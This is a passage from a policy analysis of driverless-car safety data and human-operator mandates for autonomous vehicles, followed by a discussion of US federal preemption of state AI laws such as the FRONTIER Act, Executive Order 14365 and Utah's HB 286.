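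The agreement on injuries is reassuring, though each figure depends on some judgment. For its dashboard, Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so it raises the injury crash rate for human drivers. Without that correction, the 82% reduction on the dashboard would be about 74%, which is still large.

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues included were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments were also more than 80% less frequent. Newer cars don't explain it either. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

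The results are weaker for some cities and types of crash. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and a rate 3% higher than humans' in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. For crashes with cyclists, Waymo's rate was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's dashboard, which uses much more data, now shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

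None of these figures covers freeways or snow, and they are little help in judging other companies. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage data by comparing the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, but this can't show which crash more often. Teoh and colleagues want every company to be required to report its mileage by month and location. Without those reports, officials can hardly base permits on results.

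### Too few miles to judge deaths

Nobody died in a crash involving a driverless car in the data that Teoh and colleagues used, but the data covered only 50 million miles of driving by Waymo's cars. Human drivers in the same places had one fatal crash for every 45 million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a death.

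At the same human rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have included about six fatal crashes. With numbers this small, one or two deaths could change the conclusion. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference.

Even a clear count would need careful interpretation, because these studies include crashes that weren't the car's fault. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove away. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on tucson.com, found this was the only death in Waymo's federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026.

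### What crash rates miss

Two other companies show how quickly one crash can end a driverless programme. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its human safety driver failed to brake in time. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and the Cruise car dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because officials believed the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere and recalled its cars, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis.

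Cruise's California permit is a good example of one that depends on results. The state didn't need to decide in advance whether driverless cars were safe, and it could stop Cruise without stopping Waymo.

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. By December 2025, Austin's school district had counted about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after Waymo had changed its software to prevent this. No child was hurt. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars that month to update their software. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

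Firefighters in San Francisco complained in 2023 that driverless cars had blocked their engines and driven into emergency scenes dozens of times. If a car delays an ambulance, the victim may be a patient several streets away who won't appear in any crash report. Regulators should therefore count these obstructions and illegal passes separately, and shouldn't excuse them because the injury rate is low.

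Every self-driving car in a fleet may share the same software fault, whereas one human driver's mistake around a school bus doesn't spread to other drivers. But one good update can fix the whole fleet. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix.

### Laws that require a human on board

Early bills requiring a human operator mostly covered trucks. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed two bills that would have required a trained human in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, backed both bills, but Governor Newsom vetoed them, saying state regulators already had the authority they needed.

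California has since written rules that would let driverless trucks onto its roads. On 5 August 2026, the state's Teamsters sued several state agencies over the rules, leaving the next governor to balance labor's concerns against a tech industry priority (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The union says around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of the rules (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*).

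Colorado Governor Jared Polis vetoed a similar truck bill in 2025. He argued that it would stifle innovation and make roads less safe, since driver error is the leading cause of accidents. A 2026 bill, HB 26-1286, would instead have let voters decide whether commercial self-driving vehicles over 26,000 pounds need a human operator. According to CBS News' *Coloradans could vote on requiring human operators in autonomous trucks*, this version would expire after five years.

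Other proposals also cover taxis. An Iowa bill that advanced in February, HF 2375, would require a licensed driver in every commercial self-driving vehicle, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Self-driving cars would need a human in the vehicle* (2026). A proposal before Boston's city council in 2025 would have required a human safety operator in self-driving cars and a study of their effects before the city allowed a commercial service.

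A state whose law already assumes a driver can also keep out driverless cars by leaving that law unchanged. In July, Teamsters Local 639's *DC TEAMSTERS, LABOR COALITION DEMAND CITY COUNCIL REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL* (2026) counted seven states where bills to legalize driverless vehicles had failed that year, including New York, Illinois and Virginia.

One federal rule effectively requires a human operator in trucks, though it doesn't mention self-driving. Someone must place warning signs on the road around a disabled truck, and a truck with nobody aboard can't do that. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) explains that Aurora, a driverless trucking company, has a waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Aurora must renew the waiver every three months, and other companies have to apply for their own. The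 BUILD America bill would let every truck use the beacons.

That bill would still require a human on board when a driverless vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children. This requirement is much easier to defend than a general mandate, because a mistake with a tanker of chlorine could kill far more bystanders than one with a load of furniture.

### Safety and jobs

The Teamsters openly give two reasons for these laws, public safety and drivers' jobs. Nate McCarty, a Colorado truck driver quoted in Teamsters Local 455's *COLORADO TEAMSTERS DEMAND STATEWIDE REFERENDUM ON DRIVERLESS TRUCKS* (2026), said driverless trucks would be "disastrous to public safety" in the Rocky Mountains and would threaten the livelihoods of thousands of drivers. In Iowa, a Teamsters lobbyist argued that the technology "just isn't there yet" and called the bill a public safety measure.

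In Illinois, the Teamsters campaigned against a pilot programme mainly over jobs. Chris Duncan, a delivery driver quoted in Teamsters Joint Council 25's *ILLINOIS TEAMSTERS DEMAND LAWMAKERS REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL* (2026), asked whether legislators would protect "good, family-sustaining jobs" or replace them with machines. Wanting to keep a job that pays for a family's health care is reasonable, but that reason would apply equally if the machines never crashed, so it isn't evidence that a human makes the vehicle safer.

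The mandates look much like Illinois's therapy law on the first two parts of the test for protectionism, stated motive and lobbying. Waymo and the carmakers have a commercial interest in opposing them. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) accuses the union of abandoning its history of adapting to new technology, but a union can adapt to better trucks more easily than to trucks that can run without its members.

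In the cities where Waymo's taxis have driven tens of millions of miles, the evidence points strongly against a mandate, because many passengers would otherwise ride with a human driver who crashes more. No study comparable to Waymo's exists for driverless trucks. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and spends most of its time at highway speeds, which the taxi studies don't cover. McCarty fairly objects to governors grouping professional truckers with other motorists. A driverless truck should have to be safer than the driver it would replace, who is probably sober and experienced.

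A legislator could reasonably require humans in self-driving trucks for a few years while companies collect data. Colorado's five-year limit fits that reasoning, although a requirement that ended once a company met a stated crash rate would fit it better. A mandate with neither an end date nor a crash-rate target mainly protects jobs. Milder rules already cover crash reporting, recalls and permits, and a second Iowa bill would make the owner of a self-driving vehicle liable for injuries, damage and traffic violations.

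The BUILD America bill would require remote staff who perform the driving task to hold a commercial driver's licence and to be in the United States. The licence has an obvious safety purpose. The location rule may help with supervision, but it also keeps the work from going to cheaper drivers abroad.

If legislators want to protect drivers' incomes, they could tax driverless miles and spend the money on drivers who lose work. Passengers would pay more, but the tax wouldn't keep safer cars off the road.

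### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose a city keeps out 1,000 driverless taxis for a year, and each would have driven 50,000 miles, for a total of 50 million. Assume that each of those miles would have replaced a mile of human driving, that the cars would have done as well as Waymo's have elsewhere, and that the fleet is small enough that its cars would rarely have hit each other.

Waymo's dashboard lists 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo's cars would have 155 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 50 million miles, including about 10 fewer serious ones. The rates from Teoh and colleagues are lower for both groups, partly because they leave out unreported human crashes, and imply about 60 fewer injury crashes over the same distance. The third row of the table shows a hypothetical fleet that injures people 50% more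 often than human drivers do.

| Assumption | Human injury crashes per million miles | Driverless injury crashes per million miles | Effect of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's published rates | 3.77 | 0.67 | 155 more injury crashes |
| Rates from Teoh and colleagues | 1.49 | 0.28 | About 60 more |
| Invented poor fleet | 3.77 | 5.66 | About 94 fewer |

Assuming that every Waymo mile replaces a mile of human driving overstates the safety benefit. Streetsblog USA (2026) cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. But at Waymo's crash rates, the fleet would still reduce injury crashes if only 18% of its miles replaced human driving, so congestion is a better argument against empty taxis than injuries are.

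The third row matters more, since a city can't be sure that a new company will match Waymo. If the only possibilities were a fleet as good as Waymo's and the invented poor one, allowing all 1,000 cars at once would reduce expected injuries if the chance of getting the good fleet were at least 38%. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Neither calculation includes the chance that a terrible early crash turns the public against every company.

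A trial permit would avoid most of that gamble. If the city let in 200 cars for three months, they would drive 2.5 million miles. A fleet like Waymo's would have about two injury crashes in that distance, human drivers about nine, and the poor fleet about 14. Officials could stop the poor fleet after roughly five more injury crashes than human drivers would have caused. But if the fleet turned out to be good, keeping the other 800 cars off the road during the trial would have led to about 31 additional injury crashes.

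A human-operator mandate would formally allow all 1,000 cars to operate. If an operator costs $30 an hour and a taxi averages 15 miles an hour, the mandate adds $2 to the cost of each mile, or $100 million a year for the fleet. At Waymo's rate, the cars would have about 34 injury crashes a year without operators. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car a likely or possible main cause in 10 of its 64 crashes. If injury crashes follow the same pattern, a perfect operator might prevent about five of the 34, at a cost of $20 million each. Few companies would run the service at that cost, so passengers would go back to human drivers, and most of the 155 injury crashes the city could have avoided would happen.

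## State and federal power over AI rules

To combine strict rules for frontier models with light rules for everyday uses, some government has to impose duties on frontier developers, and some government has to stop states from banning whole classes of consumer use. Congress could do both in one act, but none of the main federal proposals since 2025 does. The FRONTIER Act would regulate frontier models but leave state bans in place, while the proposals that would do the most to block state bans contain no rules for frontier models.

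### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Section 9 of the bill *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who deploy or use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. Illinois could therefore keep its ban on AI therapy, and any other state could copy it.

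The word "new" in the clause is ambiguous. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the clause as aimed at state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all already enacted. All three would survive if "new" means "passed after the federal act", but parts of each might not if it means "beyond what federal law requires". Illinois's audit requirement is the hardest case because the legislature approved it in 2026 but the audits don't start until 2028.

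The clause may also reach further than its sponsors intended. It counts any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model as a developer, whatever the model's size. Most of the clause is about catastrophic risk, but the part on reporting also mentions "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting these to catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers.

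Suppose a company trained its own model for a therapy app, and a state required it to report every suicide attempt by an adult user. The company could argue that Section 9 displaces this duty, and the state could answer that it was regulating the app's deployment. If the company won, the state could still ban the app but could not require the company to report injuries. Anyone who prefers mild rules to bans should want the state to have the reporting power rather than the power to ban. Limiting the reporting clause to catastrophic incidents would fix this.

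States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in could receive companies' reports and sue for penalties under the federal act. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, so a weak federal lawsuit could delay a stronger state one. California's case against OpenAI would probably be unaffected, because it relies on general unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

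### From a moratorium to a floor

Congress first considered limiting state AI laws without setting federal rules of its own. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after a backlash from state attorneys general, consumer groups and lawmakers of both parties, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. If the moratorium had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months later.

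Representative Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, has since played down the moratorium. He called it a "messaging amendment" and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. He said his point was that the federal government should go first and define which matters belong to the states. Judging by past practice, a moratorium was an odd way to do this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically displace state law without a federal replacement, and that the major laws that did displace it usually had bipartisan support.

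Republican leaders tried again to block state AI rules in November 2025. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that President Trump asked them to do it through the annual defense bill or a separate one. They couldn't get the provision into the defense bill.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI rules ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an order can't do so by itself. But it can send federal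 lawyers to court, where a judge may find that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, and it can threaten to withhold federal funding from a state.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for the law it wanted from Congress. Under the framework, states should not regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or unduly burden lawful uses of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The limit on burdening lawful uses is the closest any of these proposals comes to ruling out blanket rules on consumer uses. The framework would leave in place general child-protection laws, zoning, and rules on a state's own use of AI. It doesn't bind Congress, but Latham & Watkins treats it as a blueprint for a bill the president would probably sign.

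It had no frontier rule to go with this. It told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules, preferring to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards, Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC*.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft of 4 June, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving laws on use and deployment alone. Trahan's office said this would override a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks, and would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected that the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans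 and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about state laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The statement would call such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Preemption is implied when federal and state law can't operate together, even though Congress never said it was displacing state law. EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only sets out how an agency interprets the law, and a court could disagree.

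By then Colorado had already replaced its act with one that relies mainly on notices. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the old one but before any court ruled. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but the episode suggests that federal pressure can weaken a state law without a federal statute or a court victory.

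The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, dropped most of the June draft's preemption, keeping only the three areas in Section 9. That won over several critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state laws (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). King reports that he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft, endorsed the bill, according to a Trahan press release copied by Capitol Releases. ARI still objected, partly because the bill's preemption would never expire, while the draft's would have expired after three years.

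Trahan's outline of 19 November completed the shift from a federal ceiling on state AI rules to a federal floor that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement.

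### A Republican frontier bill in Utah

The fight over state frontier laws is not purely partisan. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work in sales at Google, proposed HB 286 in 2026. The bill used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.

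A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia withdrew it, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

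HB 286 didn't ban any everyday use of AI, and apart from its child protection plan it resembled SB 53. So the administration was trying to stop a state from passing a light frontier law when there was no federal one, as well as resisting heavy-handed rules on consumers. Its attitude to frontier models changed soon afterwards. Bullock dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and by June Trump was expanding federal testing and restricting Anthropic's models.

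Opposing the White House did not obviously hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though voters may have had other reasons for supporting him. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

### Two imagined state laws

Suppose one state requires every large developer to pass an outside audit every three months, which is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit. Suppose another state copies Illinois and bans AI therapy.

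| Federal measure | Does it set binding frontier rules? | Could a state require stricter audits? | Could a state ban AI therapy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14365 | No | Yes, at the risk of a lawsuit and lost funds | Yes, at the same risk |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No | No | Not if the ban "unduly" burdens a lawful use |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Yes | Not for three years | Yes |
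| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who holds both halves of the position wants a row with "yes" in the first column of answers and "no" in the last, but no row has both. The White House framework is less helpful on the last question than it looks, because Illinois could argue that unlicensed therapy isn't a lawful use.

A floor is easy to apply to the audit law, since a developer can pass the federal audit once a year and the state's audit four times. It is harder to apply when the two laws disagree about what makes people safer. If a state ordered developers to publish test results that federal law lets them redact for security, some people would consider the state's rule more protective, while others would say it would help hackers. Trahan's full text will have to specify who decides whether a state rule is more protective.

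A federal floor would not stop states from banning consumer uses of AI, because a ban nearly always looks more protective than a disclosure rule and would therefore survive. People who want to govern extreme risks without blanket rules on consumer uses could accept a floor for frontier developers, but they need a ceiling for rules on adults' everyday uses. Congress could forbid states to prohibit a whole class of AI services for adults and still let them require disclosures, tests and injury reports. The SELF DRIVE Act would do something like this for one field by stopping states from prohibiting automated driving.

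Even that might leave a large gap, because most preemption proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws, which include existing state licensing laws. A state that couldn't pass a new ban on AI therapy might reach the same result by prosecuting chatbot companies for practising without a licence. Just Security points out that the phrase seems to come from constitutional doctrines with other purposes, such as protecting religious practice, and that courts may give it a meaning legislators didn't expect. A clause meant to stop professions from using licensing to shut out AI competitors would therefore have to name licensing laws, which would make it much more controversial.

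### Why the states want to go first

Fiefia argued at a debate in Washington on 1 December that states stepped in because Congress didn't, and that they can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Decent evidence supports this. California's thresholds spread to New York and Illinois, and the June draft took its revenue test from them. Zweifel-Keegan observes that the draft also built on Illinois's main innovation, compulsory audits, only days after the state's legislature passed them.

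States can also change their rules faster. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the preemption period in the June draft. The objection is stronger against the July bill, which has no expiry date.

The most practical worry is timing. Carson complains that the FRONTIER Act would restrict the states at once, although the private bodies meant to check the largest developers would take years to set up. If the July bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If the first licence were then issued in February 2028, the largest developers would have until February 2029 to hire a verifier, almost two years after the states had lost the power to impose new audits. The bill's lighter compliance audits wouldn't depend on those licences, so the gap would be partial. Congress could close it by letting state rules lapse only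 when the matching federal duty begins.

Fiefia would give the federal government authority over catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. This is close to the division in the FRONTIER Act, under which most of what HB 286 covers would fall to the federal government. Presumably he would hand over those risks only after Congress had acted on them.

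### The case against fifty rulebooks

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI cross state lines. A pathogen designed with a model in Texas could kill people in Ohio, so each state has some claim to a say in the rules, even though it can't protect itself alone.

Industry's argument is more about cost. Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. At the December debate, he cited laws that make a company verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. He also warned that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 of the AI bills introduced in 2025.

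CCIA's chief economist estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. If only half of that revenue appeared, the saving would be about $320 billion. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if they are right, the FRONTIER Act would probably bring little of this benefit, because the speed of AI adoption in hospitals and shops depends mostly on rules for deployers and users, which the bill leaves to the states.

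So far, state rules differ far more on consumer uses, which the bill doesn't address, than on frontier AI. The three frontier laws have almost the same thresholds and definitions, and a developer can meet the deadlines in all three by reporting imminent risks of death or serious injury within 24 hours and other incidents within 72. On consumer uses, by contrast, a company may offer a therapy chatbot in Utah but not in Illinois, and from January a chatbot for teenagers will face a list of forbidden features in New York and a risk assessment in California. Schruers's own example, age checks, is also a consumer rule.

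The states' frontier laws could still diverge. If 20 states each required a yearly audit by a different auditor, one developer would need 20 audits a year, and the few people able to do them well would spend their time repeating each other's work. That would cost the company money and make the public less safe. This duplication is the best reason for a federal ceiling on audit requirements, since a federal floor wouldn't prevent it. Congress could address it by making states accept a federal audit and letting them ask only for what that audit left out.

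### What the polls asked

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but it is hard to tell from the published survey questions which kind they want. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 65% of respondents to a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. That answer could come from someone who fears an engineered pandemic, someone whose nephew got dangerous advice from a chatbot, or someone who wants strict laws on frontier AI but no ban on AI therapy.

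November's exit polls are even harder to interpret. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills.

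The wording of a poll on consumer rules would probably affect the results a great deal. "Should companies be allowed to replace therapists with chatbots?" and "Should the state stop adults from using a therapy app that helped patients in a trial?" both invite a no, but answering no to the first supports Illinois's law, while answering no to the second opposes it. Politicians on either side could commission a poll whose wording favored their position.

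### Who would vote for both halves?

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill, enacting it would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. Obernolte has said that anything substantive must be bipartisan because of the 60-vote rule, and Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, thinks the same is true of any attempt to override state laws.

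The frontier half has a plausible coalition. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party. Trahan's switch to a federal floor makes the bill easier for Democrats to support but removes what industry most wanted. The Carnegie Endowment found that federal rules are most likely to pass when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal one. Under a floor, companies would have to follow the federal rule and might still face state ones.

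Trade groups' enthusiasm seems to depend on preemption. Two of them backed the June draft, but when Trahan's office published praise from nine organizations for the narrower July bill, CCIA was not among them. Its absence doesn't mean it opposes the bill, and some developers have themselves asked for tougher frontier rules.

Industry has also spent money to influence the outcome. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state AI regulation, planned to spend many millions of dollars against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Industry opposition failed in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him in May to veto.

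Licensed professions have been much less visible in Washington. Public Citizen listed medical professionals among the opponents of the 2025 moratorium, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the June draft. The professions have little reason to fight the FRONTIER Act, since it doesn't affect licensing. A bill that stopped states from reserving therapy, legal advice or truck driving for humans would give therapists, lawyers and Teamsters in every state a reason to call their representatives. Adding that provision to the FRONTIER Act could therefore lose votes the act needs.

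Safety groups are unlikely to make up the loss. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the June draft's focus on catastrophic risk, but he opposed its preemption partly because states had done more on child safety and consumer protection. Groups like his have reason to defend state consumer laws. In the long debate over data privacy, Democrats in Congress have also preferred federal standards that states can exceed to ones they can't, as Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* reports.

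A bargain is possible, since Trump's veto gives Republicans something to trade. They could ask for a limit on bans for adults in return for a frontier law with a floor. But the White House has asked for broad preemption, the Democrats want almost none, and few people in either party have campaigned for this combination. A frontier law alone seems more likely, though even that may take a while. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

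Until then, the states will decide both questions. Democrats flipped six governorships in November and took full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. For people who oppose blanket rules on everyday uses, governors' vetoes and committee amendments therefore matter more than anything in Section 9. Vetoes and amendments have brought them some success on chatbot advice and driverless trucks, but much less on therapy.
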